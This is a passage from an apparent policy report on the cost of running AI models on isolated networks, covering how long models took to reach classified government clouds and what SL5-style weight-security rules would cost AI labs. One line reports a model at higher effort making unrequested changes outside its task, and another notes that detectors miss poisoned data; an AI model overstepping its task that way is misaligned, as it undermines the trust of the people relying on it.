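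The instructions had about as much effect as the choice of model. When the researchers told the models to put the usefulness of the report first, Opus found 84 of the 92 details instead of all 92, and GPT-5.5 found 82 instead of 91. GLM found 89 with either set of instructions. An isolated site can improve its instructions without importing anything.

The comparison favors the open model in one way, because the researchers chose three models of similar ability although stronger closed models, such as Fable 5, had been public since June. yaroslavvb rates GLM 5.2 as level with GPT-5.4 and 3.4 months behind the best closed models. The study therefore compares an open model with ordinary closed ones, and an agency that could otherwise have used the best closed model would probably lose more capability than the study shows.

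The test also did not include an air gap. The researchers reached all three models over the internet, and each model worked from the supplied evidence in a single pass. The $75 for GLM is what an online service would charge for the computing. An agency with an air-gapped system has to buy the machines and pay for them even when they are idle. For a few hundred reports a year, that would cost far more than any price in the table.

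But many analysts wouldn't use a closed model for this work anyway. Vasan and colleagues surveyed 18 practitioners. Only three used language models to analyze their logs, and 13 named data privacy as an obstacle. For these analysts, the realistic alternative to an isolated model is a set of fixed rules. The rules the researchers tested scored 0.16 on matching techniques, compared with 0.72 for GLM.

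### Fitting a model onto smaller computers

Leading open models also need large machines. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. At 16 bits each, they would fill 5.6 terabytes, and storing them would take 30 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each. At 4 bits each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes and fit on eight such chips, with a little room left for the model's working memory.

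Developers quantize models for that saving, but the weights become less precise. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, compared with more than 65,000 for a 16-bit number. Rounding changes each weight slightly, and the errors can add up over a long chain of reasoning. Developers can reduce the damage by keeping the most sensitive weights at higher precision, or by training the model with rounded weights from the start.

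An agency can't use the scores that Raschka and Vasan and colleagues report to work out how much capability its own copy of a model would lose through compression. Once somebody has measured the loss, Raschka's index gives a way to judge it. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 14 points higher than Amazon's Ergo, so a 14-point loss would bring it down to Ergo's level and increase its lag from 93 days to 177. A loss of two or three points would matter much less than a slow approval process.

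A site with too few chips can also keep the full model and have it use less computing on each problem, which Anthropic's models allow through an effort setting. On CursorBench, a programming test run by the software company Cursor, Fable 5.1 scored 73.4% at the highest setting and 68.0% at medium. That is a modest loss, and the medium score was still slightly higher than that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting.

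More computing doesn't always raise scores. On another programming test, FrontierCode, Fable 5.1 did best at medium effort. At higher settings it solved more of the problems but also made small changes outside the task, and the test counts any such change as a failure.

Scarce chips also slow work down. When Anthropic had five agents share the ProgramBench tasks, they reached a score of 60% in half the time one agent needed, but used more computing in total. Anthropic's timing method assumed that each agent ran at a fixed speed. At an isolated site, the five agents would have to share a limited number of chips, so they might save much less time.

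The ordinary processors and memory used alongside a model can also affect its results. Anthropic describes earlier versions of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, as very sensitive to time limits and machine resources. The current version allows more time and gives some tasks more memory. A site that runs agents on old servers may see failures that the model didn't cause.

### Training a model on specialist data

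An isolated agency can fine-tune an open-weight model, or train it further, on its own examples, including classified ones. The tuned model might beat a stronger general model on a narrow task. No public test seems to show this for a model tuned on classified data, but an agency with such a result might well keep it secret.

In their threat intelligence study, Vasan and colleagues describe earlier systems that researchers had trained specifically to recognize attack techniques. Each works with only one format of evidence and a fixed list of techniques, so it needs retraining when the list changes. A general model can read the new list in its instructions. The researchers did not compare the specialist systems with the three language models, so a specialist might still do better on the format it was trained on.

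Tuning also requires examples with correct answers, which were so scarce that Vasan and colleagues had to make their own. In a classified setting, only people with clearances could do that labeling, and they are often the analysts whose time the model is supposed to save. The agency would have to repeat the training and testing whenever it replaced the underlying model. If it delayed upgrades to avoid that work, its tuned model would have to outperform a general model several months newer.

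## How quickly AI models have reached classified networks

The first major language model on an isolated US government network arrived more than a year after its public release. By January 2026, the wait had fallen to five weeks for a new OpenAI model. Nearly all the dates come from the companies that sell the models. These companies rarely mention a model that arrived late or not at all, so typical waits are probably longer than the recorded ones.

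An asterisk in the table marks a date that comes only from an announcement. The model may have gone live somewhat earlier, and many users would have waited longer for their own office's approval. The last column gives the number of days from public release to first availability.

| Model and network | Public release | First available | Authorization for real use | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Microsoft's top secret cloud | March 14, 2023 | May 2, 2024 | January 16, 2025*, for the whole service | 415 |
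| Claude 3 and 3.5, Palantir's secret-level platform | March 4 and June 20, 2024 | November 7, 2024* | Platform already accredited | 140 to 248 |
| GPT-4o, Microsoft's top secret cloud | May 13, 2024 | January 16, 2025* | January 16, 2025* | 248 |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Amazon's top secret cloud | October 22, 2024 | January 13, 2025* | In place at launch | 83 |
| o3, Los Alamos National Laboratory | April 16, 2025 | August 28, 2025* | No date announced | 134 |
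| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Amazon's secret cloud | September 29, 2025 | November 22, 2025* | No date announced | 54 |
| GPT-5.2, Microsoft's secret and top secret clouds | December 11, 2025 | January 15, 2026* | Service already authorized | 35 |
| ChatGPT and Grok, Maven Smart System | Versions not named | Before September 10, 2026* | In use by then | Unknown |
| Google's models | Versions not named | Agreement only, April 2026* | Unknown | Unknown |

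### Microsoft's isolated GPT-4

Microsoft began working on an isolated model in 2022, before GPT-4 was public, and spent 18 months on it. Manson reports that the work included overhauling an AI supercomputer in Iowa. William Chappell, the Microsoft executive in charge, said the team wasn't sure how to do it at first. The service went live on May 2, 2024, 415 days after OpenAI released GPT-4.

Microsoft probably spent most of the 415-day wait building a place where the model could run without the internet. A connected service could have used Microsoft's existing data centers, so much of the wait was due to isolation. But Microsoft had to build this place only once, so the 415 days are a poor guide to how long the next model would take.

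Analysts still couldn't give the service classified data until the intelligence agencies had tested and accredited it. Microsoft's *Unlocking new possibilities* (2025) announced their authorization on January 16, 2025, under Intelligence Community Directive 503, which governs how US spy agencies approve computer systems. That was 259 days after the service went live and 674 days after GPT-4's release.

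By that time the service offered authorized users GPT-4o, a newer model than the one Microsoft first installed. Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had released a better model that these users did not have, the full version of o1, which reasons through a problem at length before it answers.

DISA, the Pentagon's information technology agency, approved the same service for secret data in early February 2025, according to Microsoft (2025). Washington Technology's *Microsoft’s Azure OpenAI authorized for all defense operations* (2025) reported in April that the company had approval at every level from public data to top secret. Top secret users received approval a few weeks before secret users, although their data is more sensitive. Different officials decide at the two levels, and the order of approval seems to have depended more on their schedules than on how much protection the data needed.

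### Claude in Palantir's and Amazon's clouds

Anthropic reached classified networks through companies that already ran accredited systems there. It announced a partnership with Palantir and Amazon on November 7, 2024, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic partners with AWS and Palantir to provide AI models* (2024) covered the same day. The press release, which appears in TechPowerUp's *Anthropic and Palantir Partner to Bring Claude AI Models to AWS* (2024), names only the Claude 3 and 3.5 families. The first users waited 140 days from the model's release if they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out in June, or 248 days if they had one of the Claude 3 models released in March.

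Amazon's own classified service followed two months later. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, sells access to several developers' models through a product called Bedrock, which launched in the top secret cloud on January 13, 2025 (AWS News Feed, 2025). According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock launches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, Bedrock already had authority to operate there and came with the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model had been public for 83 days.

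That Claude model remained Anthropic's best public model until Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out six weeks later. During those weeks, an analyst with a top secret clearance and a Bedrock account could use a Claude model as good as any available to the public. A developer's models improve in jumps, so an isolated site that has caught up doesn't fall behind until the next one. The formula for the average lag instead assumes that public models improve a little every day.

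Amazon's classified customers waited longer than 83 days for their first model from Bedrock. Commercial customers had been using the service since September 2023, 473 days before it opened in the top secret cloud. The wait for the model looks short because AWS could prepare the service while older Claude models were released and replaced, then load the newest one at the end.

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock is now available* (2025) announced the service's launch in the Secret-East region on November 22, 2025, ten months after the top secret launch. The secret and top secret regions are both isolated, so isolation alone can't explain the delay. The new service offered a government version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose public version had come out 54 days earlier, and Amazon's own Nova Lite, which had been public for almost a year. Nova Lite couldn't have arrived much earlier because Bedrock wasn't yet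 available in the region.

### OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos

Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designs nuclear weapons, instead ran a company's model on a government supercomputer. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to put "o1 or another o-series model" on the supercomputer, Venado. The laboratory first had to move Venado to a classified network, where it planned to share the machine with Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the other two nuclear weapons laboratories.

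On August 28, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running o3, which had been public for 134 days. The agreement with OpenAI, made seven months earlier, did not commit OpenAI to one model, so the laboratory could install o3 instead of o1, which had been public for 266 days. But OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks before the announcement, so Los Alamos started one generation behind.

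Venado has 2,560 Grace Hopper chips, each combining an ordinary processor with a graphics processor suited to AI. Scientists at three laboratories also need these chips for work such as studying how plutonium ages, so a model that uses more computing per question leaves less for that work. In a commercial cloud, OpenAI could meet the extra demand with other machines.

### GPT-5.2 in five weeks

The shortest wait in the table is for a model added to a service that officials had already approved. Microsoft released GPT-5.2 to businesses on December 11, 2025 (Microsoft, 2025). It added the model to its secret and top secret clouds 35 days later, according to *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure* (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft had sped up its release schedule for government customers at their request. The 35-day wait was close to the 30 days that the Pentagon now wants for all new models.

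At METR's four-month doubling time, the first of these waits, 415 days, leaves an isolated agent with about a tenth of the public agent's time horizon. The latest, 35 days, leaves it with about four-fifths.

GPT-5.2 is a favorable case, because Microsoft chose to publicize it and because models become more outdated after they arrive. An office still using GPT-5.2 in early September 2026 had a nine-month-old model. How often the classified clouds received new models in between matters as much as the 35-day delay, but it can't be determined from one announcement.

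### Arrivals since May 2026

Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) names the eight companies that agreed in May to supply the Pentagon's classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Several were already on those networks. An agreement doesn't mean that analysts have access to a model, and there is much less evidence about what has been delivered since.

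The best evidence comes from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. He told reporters on September 10 that users of Maven, Palantir's military data platform, had seen "the newer versions" of ChatGPT and had also tried Grok, Vincent reported. He didn't say which versions, so outsiders can't calculate how long they took to reach Maven.

It is even less clear when Google's Gemini was first used on a secret network. Google sells an air-gapped version of its cloud, and the Fudan analysis cites an April 28 Reuters report that Google had signed a deal to supply models for classified work, but neither fact establishes the date. Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's connected portal for unclassified work, but evidently not the first on the isolated networks.

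### Chinese military hospitals

A military can use open-weight models without negotiating with a vendor. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model for download on January 20, 2025. In March, the South China Morning Post reported that a People's Liberation Army hospital had put a version called R1-70B on its own servers to suggest treatment plans to doctors, at most about two months after R1's release.

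The hospital got R1-70B, a smaller model trained on the full R1's answers. It has about a tenth of R1's 671 billion parameters, needs far less hardware and is less capable. The hospital therefore gave up more capability by running it locally than the model's age alone suggests.

Local servers may also be connected to the internet, and a hospital probably faces easier security reviews than a spy agency. Even with those advantages, the hospital was not clearly faster than Amazon, which needed 54 days to bring a closed model into its secret cloud. Free access to the weights helps an agency that has no willing vendor, but it may save little time for one whose vendor already has a classified service.

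### How long connected government systems take

GenAI.mil handles information up to level 5 and has no air gap, which makes it a useful comparison. When the Pentagon unveiled it in December 2025, officials said that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok would soon join Gemini. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced the plan for ChatGPT on February 9. ChatGPT arrived 203 days later, on August 31, after the months of security testing that Tucker reported. It was about eight weeks behind schedule.

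Other connected systems got new models faster. On August 28, AWS added Grok 4.6 to GovCloud, its connected cloud for government customers, while the model was still its maker's newest flagship (AWS, 2026). At least on that day, GovCloud customers were not behind the public version.

The same model can also reach different connected systems weeks apart. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reported on August 4 that agencies could use GPT-5.6 through a government-approved version of ChatGPT Enterprise. Two of the three GPT-5.6 models reached GovCloud on August 24, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Microsoft's *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026) announced that all three, including the most capable, Sol, were available in its connected government cloud on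 September 9. GPT-5.6 took 36 days to spread across the three connected services, one day longer than GPT-5.2 took to reach Microsoft's isolated ones.

GovCloud customers also had long waits between models. AWS added GPT-5.4 on June 3, 82 days before it added the two GPT-5.6 models (AWS, 2026). Those customers still lacked Sol, the best GPT-5.6 model, and an air gap can't be the reason because GovCloud isn't air-gapped.

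GPT-4o offers the closest comparison between connected and isolated systems because Microsoft brought the same model to both. On August 12, 2024, 91 days after the model's release, Microsoft announced that its connected government cloud had approval for GPT-4o under FedRAMP High, the strictest tier of the federal program that clears cloud services for unclassified work. The top secret authorization came 248 days after release, and isolation could account for the 157-day difference.

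The Pentagon's approvals show a similar delay. DISA had cleared Microsoft's OpenAI service for levels 4 and 5 by September 3, 2024, and cleared it for level 6, the only air-gapped level of the three, about five months later, in early February 2025.

Subtracting a connected system's wait from an isolated one's gives a rough limit on the delay that isolation could have caused:

| Isolated deployment | Its wait | Connected comparison | Left for the gap |
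|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, release to authorization | 674 days | ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, announcement to launch: 203 days | 471 days |
| GPT-4o, release to authorization | 248 days | GPT-4o in Microsoft's connected government cloud: 91 days | 157 days |
| GPT-5.2, release to availability | 35 days | No matching date | At most 35 days |

The GPT-4 figure is the least reliable. ChatGPT's 203 days are counted from an announcement, while GPT-4's 674 days are counted from its public release and include most of the time Microsoft spent building its first isolated service. The periods are also two years apart, and officials may have become quicker or slower at judging AI products in between.

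The 157 days for GPT-4o are easier to interpret, but they probably overstate the effect of isolation too. Microsoft may have sought the unclassified approval first because it had more unclassified customers. The intelligence agencies' authorization also covered 25 other products, which may have delayed approval of the OpenAI service. Secrecy rules, such as the need for cleared officials, probably account for some of the wait as well.

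The air gap could have delayed GPT-5.2 by at most five weeks, even if a connected network would have received the model immediately. That limit applies to a new version of a familiar model from a vendor whose service is already approved. For a vendor's first product, the long wait is for approval, and GenAI.mil's experience with ChatGPT suggests that this wait can exceed half a year on a connected network too.

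The isolated system has sometimes had the newer model. When Anthropic announced approval for unclassified use of Claude at levels 4 and 5 in Amazon's connected cloud, the approval covered the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the smaller Claude 3 Haiku. Amazon's top secret cloud launched with the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Missing services

Cloud customers buy tools along with a model. When Bedrock opened in the top secret cloud, it had three of the five features AWS named in its announcement: a control console, a place to try out prompts, and Guardrails, which filters a model's inputs and outputs. It lacked Knowledge Bases, which connects a model to a customer's documents, and Agents, which lets a model carry out tasks with other software. Commercial customers had been able to use both since November 2023.

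An agency with capable programmers could work around the lack of Knowledge Bases by building its own document search. AWS also supplied Titan Text Embeddings, a model that turns passages into lists of numbers so that software can find the passages closest in meaning to a question. The lack of Agents was harder to work around, because programmers would have had to write and secure the software that lets a model take actions.

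AWS planned to add both features later. When it opened Bedrock in the secret cloud in November 2025, it advertised services for running agents. In January 2026, Microsoft listed better support for agents among its next steps for the classified clouds.

Microsoft's connected government customers also had to wait for its Foundry Agent Service, which runs AI agents. The service reached the connected government cloud on September 9, 2026, about sixteen months after its full commercial release. An isolated agency without an agent service in 2025 would therefore have been no worse off than many offices with internet access.

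Classified clouds have lacked ordinary software too. AWS opened its first top secret region in 2014 and its first secret region in 2017, according to its *Amazon to launch second Secret Cloud Region in 2025*. In 2025, the secret region still had defense approval only for infrastructure. The share of each company's full catalog available in its classified regions would be a better measure, but vendors' announcements mostly list what has arrived.

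Microsoft's January 2025 authorization helps show how such gaps close. It covered 26 products, including database, security and analytics software, the OpenAI service, and Azure Machine Learning, which agencies can use to train and run open-source models in the top secret cloud. From then on, an agency that disliked the available OpenAI models could run its own if it had people who could test and maintain them.

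### Replacing Claude

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic tested how fast a military can replace models already in use behind an air gap. Anthropic insisted on contract terms barring the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. The Fudan analysis cites a Reuters report of March 5, 2026 that the department had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Michael said 189 days later, on September 10, that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models.

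Michael said Maven and the rest of Palantir's work had moved "months ago". If that means at least two months, the move took about four months at most. He expected the remaining 10% to move by the end of September, roughly 30 weeks after the designation and a little later than the six months the department had given itself.

Contracting took some of this time. The Pentagon announced its agreements with the eight suppliers on May 1, eight weeks after the designation. Engineers then had to connect the new models to software written around Claude and test the results. The Pentagon has not published how long each step took.

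Replacing a vendor took much longer than the 35 days Microsoft needed to add a new version from the same developer. But the air gap doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle, since moving nine-tenths of the classified work took slightly less time than adding ChatGPT to one connected portal. However, the migration had a deadline and the attention of senior officials, and a routine change of model might get neither.

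The dispute also held back connected users. Vincent reported that it derailed the Pentagon's plans to put Claude on GenAI.mil.

Michael said that the transition had "been great". He said Maven users liked the newer ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. His account is weak evidence about quality because he was defending his department's decision while Anthropic fought it in court. He may also have been comparing new versions of ChatGPT with an old Claude that nobody had a reason to upgrade. Grok's speed depends on how many chips it has and how many people share them.

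Michael called the Pentagon's earlier reliance on a single model a mistake, because that model's developer might have fallen behind the frontier. Users on an air-gapped network can't switch to a rival model the same day, as users of a public service can, because they have only the models their agency has installed. An agency that keeps two or three vendors' models on the network therefore protects itself against a weak release as well as a contract dispute.

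### Users' accounts

Far more people use GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's connected AI portal, than could have used Microsoft's first isolated model, GPT-4. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the portal had reached almost 1.7 million users by early July 2026, more than half of the roughly three million people it is meant to serve. About 10,000 people could in theory use the isolated GPT-4 in 2024. Most military staff have no need for a top secret system, so these user counts are little help in judging which tool is better.

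User counts may also reflect orders from superiors. One official told Vincent that staff must run a product through AI at least once before bringing it into the official's office, a rule meant to force them to learn the skill. Such a rule will raise the number of users whether or not the AI's answers are good.

Another official, who pays for Claude at home, said that 20 minutes on the home computer produces as much work as four hours on government systems. That would make the home setup twelve times as fast, a much bigger difference than the factor of 1.8 that METR found between two generations of Claude in its pilot.

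The twelvefold difference doesn't measure the effect of an air gap, because the official was complaining about GenAI.mil, which is a connected system. The official objected that the portal has no API, the interface through which other programs can send work to a model, so the official couldn't build agents or have the AI work inside an email inbox. Someone presumably has to copy text in and out by hand, which would be slow even with a brand-new model.

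The complaint is only one person's estimate. The official can't take sensitive government files home, so the tasks at home and at work may differ as well as the tools. Someone who pays for Claude privately probably also has more practice with it than with the Pentagon's portal. ChatGPT had been on that portal for less than two weeks when the article appeared.

The remark about agents is also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's numbers. The department claimed in its May 1 statement that GenAI.mil users had already deployed hundreds of thousands of agents, and in July instructors were teaching sailors in Hawaii to build them. Perhaps many of these agents are saved instructions that run inside the chat window, while the official wanted agents that can read mail and operate other programs.

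An air gap doesn't rule out API access. Customers of the top secret version of Bedrock have been able to reach its models through an API since January 2025. A programmer on that air-gapped network could connect Claude to other software there, which the official using the connected portal still couldn't do twenty months later.

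## What isolating their own research would cost AI companies

An AI company that isolated its research to protect its models from theft would develop them more slowly. The main evidence about this cost comes from expert interviews and designs for isolated networks. Neither source includes a measurement of how much longer research would take, so estimates of the slowdown rely on judgment.

### Five levels of protection

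RAND (2024) created the scale behind the current plans for isolating AI companies. RAND interviewed 32 people about how thieves might copy a model's weights and how to stop them. Fourteen held senior positions at frontier AI companies, and four were former employees of such companies. The others were six national security officials, six specialists from the security industry and two experts on insider threats.

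The researchers listed 38 ways to steal the weights, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in, and estimated which attackers could use each one. They then described five security levels (SLs), each meant to stop a more capable class of attacker. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Attackers' budget for one operation | Example of a measure |
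|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 | A second login step besides the password |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Up to $10,000 | Weights stay on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and the company's own insiders | Up to $1 million | At most 100 people may run their own code on the weights |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading states | Up to $10 million | Hardware limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights |
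| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion | Weights sit on an isolated network, where nobody works alone |

RAND expects SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience much more than the lower levels. Popular machine learning software would probably fail the security review because it depends on so many outside packages. The company would have to secure all of those packages or write its own software. It would also need a security team of about 100 people with the power to overrule product managers and executives. At SL5, staff could not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to diagnose the failure of a critical system.

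At SL5, the weights sit on a completely isolated network "except for production use", which means running the finished model for customers or the company's own staff. RAND would protect production copies with sealed hardware that can run or fine-tune the model but can't release its weights. In 2024, RAND knew of no such device and judged that no company could yet reach SL5.

### What the experts disputed

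The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. Their views on the higher levels ranged from believing that SL3 measures would stop any attacker to believing that nothing would seriously hinder the strongest states. Among the SL4 and SL5 measures, they disagreed most about those expected to do the most harm to productivity, collaboration and culture. They differed widely on both how much these measures would help and how much harm they would do.

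Experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights can't be secure unless the company cuts that number drastically, for instance to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. The number matters to researchers because only people with access can run their own experiments on the best model. If 30 people in a group of 300 have access, each has to handle requests from nine colleagues on top of their own work.

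RAND suggests easing this tradeoff with restricted interfaces. A researcher could fine-tune a model by sending in data, receiving the output of its final layer and sending back corrections, without being able to read the weights. Another interface would run any code the researcher wrote but limit how much data came out. For work that fits neither interface, up to 50 people could use the weights freely in a sealed room with no network connection.

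These interfaces would help people who train or query a model more than they would help interpretability researchers, who study its internal workings. Much of the existing software for interpretability research and debugging reads the weights directly, and RAND acknowledges that such software does not comply with any of its options. Researchers would have to rewrite their tools or wait for a place in the sealed room.

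The experts also disagreed about limits on outgoing data. Some thought the limits would be extremely useful and do almost no harm to legitimate work, while others thought they would severely harm it and fail to stop theft. RAND did not publish which experts held which view, so outsiders can't tell whether the higher estimates of harm came from company staff, whose employers would bear the costs.

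### How the draft SL5 standard would change a researcher's day

Thiergart and colleagues' March 2026 draft turns SL5 into requirements for buildings, machines and staff. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, so a complete version would probably add more restrictions.

The draft's air-gapped network slows every task that starts with a download, such as installing a software package, trying a new dataset or running code from a published paper. Each file first goes to a separate staging area, where software screens it for hostile content and people review any file it flags. Local copies of popular packages would remove many of these waits. Training models to use live websites would be harder, because the team would have to build realistic copies of the sites inside the network.

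The screening may also provide less protection than the effort involved suggests. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available detectors can't reliably catch poisoned data from a sophisticated attacker. Stricter detectors would flag more harmless files, and researchers would wait longer.

The innermost part of the network consists of Weight Enclaves, isolated zones for systems with direct access to the weights of the company's most sensitive models. Training, fine-tuning, interpretability research and inference for these models all happen there. Only code that the company has tested and digitally signed may run in an Enclave, and nobody may write code interactively there.

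The signing rule mainly slows debugging. A programmer looking for a fault usually changes a line, runs the program, checks the result and tries again a few minutes later. If testing and signing each change took two hours, the programmer would get four attempts in an eight-hour day. A fault that takes ten attempts to find would take two and a half days instead of perhaps an afternoon.

Researchers could avoid many of these delays by testing their code on a smaller model first. The rest of the isolated network allows quick experiments with unreviewed code, as long as it runs in a confined environment. But some faults appear only when thousands of chips train a full-sized model, and those chips may sit idle while the programmer waits for a signature.

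All hardware on the network, including terminals in a remote office, has to be in shielded rooms without windows. Staff can't bring in phones or other wireless devices, and cameras, microphones and video calls are banned. To talk through a result with a colleague in another city, a researcher has to write it down or leave the room, and outside they can't discuss protected details over an ordinary connection.

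Only people who pass the strictest of five levels of vetting may enter these rooms without an escort, and two of them must always be present. The company interviews them and their references, and screens them again every 13 months. If a training run fails at night, an on-call engineer can't repair it from home, so it waits until morning unless two vetted people are on site.

The escort rule makes the dispute about access harder to settle. If a company gives only a few dozen people the top level of vetting, most of its researchers will need an escort to work at their own terminals. If it vets several hundred at that level, it will have more people to monitor, and a foreign state will have more people it could bribe or threaten. The company could still keep most of them away from the weights, but they would work in the same rooms as people who have access.

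### Why training might have to stay at one site

When many chips train a model together, each works on part of the data and calculates how every weight should change. The chips combine these changes, called gradients, before the next training step. A full set of gradients is about as large as the weights, so the chips need very fast connections.

Thiergart and colleagues require each Weight Enclave to stay within a single facility and forbid direct network links between Enclaves. Any transfer above the limit on outgoing data has to travel on encrypted disks. If a training run takes one step every ten seconds, the chips at a single site combine their gradients 8,640 times a day. Two sites that exchange disks daily would combine theirs only once a day. Between deliveries, each site trains its own version of the model, and the versions diverge.

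Reinforcement learning might tolerate such long gaps between exchanges better than other training. The model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked, so separate sites can make the attempts independently and share what they learned later. Thiergart and colleagues mention daily exchanges of gradients by disk as a speculative possibility, but leave open whether training across several sites would be feasible at all.

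A company barred from training across sites has to fit its largest run into one place, where the local power supply may limit the run's size. A rival without this rule could combine several data centers and train a larger model. The company's disadvantage would therefore grow as training runs became larger.

The rule could be less strict than it sounds. The draft refers to a facility, not a building, and elsewhere it requires armored, alarmed conduits for cables between buildings, so a campus might qualify. Thiergart and colleagues also haven't decided whether encrypted links between distant sites could withstand attacks by the strongest states. If such links proved safe enough to connect Enclaves, the company could avoid much of this cost.

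### What a data limit lets through

A model's weights are far larger than its answers, so a slow enough connection can carry the answers while making it impractical to steal the weights. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the speed limit, so that it holds even if an attacker has defeated every other defense. They leave each company to choose its own limit.

The table shows several possible limits for a model with two terabytes of weights. It counts each token (a word or part of a word) as four bytes of text. The limits in megabytes and kilobytes a second are illustrations.

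| Limit on outgoing data | Tokens per second | Time for all the weights to leave |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte a second | 250,000 | 23 days |
| 50 gigabytes a month (RAND, SL5) | 4,800 | 40 months |
| 10 kilobytes a second | 2,500 | 6.3 years |
| 5% of the weights a year (RAND, SL4 example) | 790 | 20 years |
| 400 kilobytes an hour (RAND, SL3 example for one server) | 28 | 570 years |

At 1 megabyte a second, an undetected thief could copy the whole model in less than a month. At 10 kilobytes a second, the theft would take more than six years, by which time the model would probably be badly out of date. The monthly limit for SL5 applies to everything that leaves the isolated network, including paper and disks, and several people have to approve each release. An SL5 company would also have to meet the stricter SL4 limit.

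A limit of 10 kilobytes a second would hardly affect staff who use the model to answer questions. It allows 216 million tokens a day, or about 160,000 words for each of 1,000 employees, which is more than most people could read in a working day.

Interpretability research would suffer much more. Suppose a model has 100 layers and each produces 10,000 two-byte numbers for every token it reads. A full record of the model's activity on a single token would be 2 megabytes and take more than three minutes to leave the Enclave. The record for a 1,000-token document would take over two days. Researchers would have to analyze these records inside the Enclave, with signed code, and take out only the results. They often don't know in advance which part of a record will be interesting, so they might need many rounds of signing to find it.

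A thief may also need much less than two terabytes. RAND notes that a copy with only 4 bits per weight can still perform well, and that even part of a model might have dangerous abilities. It advises companies to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the actual size. A thief could then export the necessary 200 gigabytes in under eight months at 10 kilobytes a second. To make the theft take six years again, the company would have to lower the limit to 1 kilobyte, or 250 tokens, a second. Its 1,000 employees would still get about 16,000 words each per day, but larger outputs would become much harder to export.

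### The cost of not serving customers

Serving the public requires sending out far more data than serving a company's own staff. Suppose each customer asks one question a day and gets a 500-word answer. A limit of 10 kilobytes a second would allow roughly 320,000 answers a day. Ten million customers would need a limit about 31 times as high, at which an attacker could copy out two terabytes of model weights in 75 days. If each customer asked ten questions a day, the limit would have to be high enough for an attacker to do so in about a week.

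Spreading the service over many sites doesn't solve the problem. A hundred sites, each limited to 10 kilobytes a second, could together send out 1 megabyte a second. A thief who broke into all of them could take a different part of the weights from each and have the whole model in 23 days. Breaking into a hundred sites is harder than breaking into one, but if they run the same software, the thief may be able to use the same flaw to get into all of them.

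Thiergart and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing no public services on the isolated network. They argue that a frontier model's economic value will come less from serving customers and more from the research it does inside the company. If they are right, a company close to automating AI research might give up little by keeping its best model to itself. But they give no figures for this shift. A company that depends on customers to pay for its chips may not be able to wait until internal research replaces that income.

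The company could keep selling weaker models from connected servers, because the draft's rules cover only models above an ability threshold that the company sets. The cost would then be the revenue it lost by selling its second-best model while rivals sold their best. It would probably lose more revenue from customers who wanted agents for long tasks than from those who wanted routine writing and summaries.

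The company could release the protected model later, once it had stronger ones. Customers would then get models late, as government users do now. The company would also learn about the model's faults later, because until the release only its own staff could find them.

A sealed device like the one RAND proposes might let companies begin sales earlier. Its designers would have to decide how much flexibility to allow, such as for copying weights to more devices when demand rises. Each added function would make the service easier to run but could give a thief another way in. Existing chips that protect data during processing are a step toward such a device.

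### AI tools inside the isolated network

Isolation disrupts research more as researchers come to rely on AI tools that run on outside servers. A programmer who asks a chatbot an occasional question can manage without it, but a team that hands whole experiments to AI agents on those servers would have to do that work itself or find a replacement.

Unlike most organizations, AI companies can replace tools lost to isolation by running their own models inside the isolated network. Thiergart and colleagues designed their network largely for this purpose. They cite OpenAI's expectation that it will have automated researchers by 2028, and their design would let a company's protected models write and run experiments on the network. Staff there could use a new model before any customer, so they would avoid the delay in getting new models that affects classified networks.

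How well this works depends on how good the company's own models are. A company with a weak coding model would have to give up a rival's better one. Its work on some tasks might then slow by a factor similar to the 1.8 in METR's pilot, even if the rest of its isolated network worked perfectly.

The data limit also applies to agents, because their experiments run outside the Weight Enclave and every command a protected model writes has to cross the boundary. If each agent writes 50 tokens a second, a limit of 10 kilobytes a second would support only 50 agents at once. The limit wouldn't restrict how much agents read, because it covers only data leaving the Enclave.

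The company could support more agents by keeping the model's reasoning inside the Enclave and sending out only its final commands. If reasoning made up nine-tenths of what the model wrote, the same limit would support 500 agents. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest that the protected model could write general plans for less capable models outside the Enclave to carry out. This would greatly reduce outgoing data, but the weaker models would do most of the detailed work.

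If agents did most of the research, the rules about rooms and staff would matter less, because agents don't need escorts or video calls. The data limit and the restrictions on training across sites would matter more.

### Protecting research ideas

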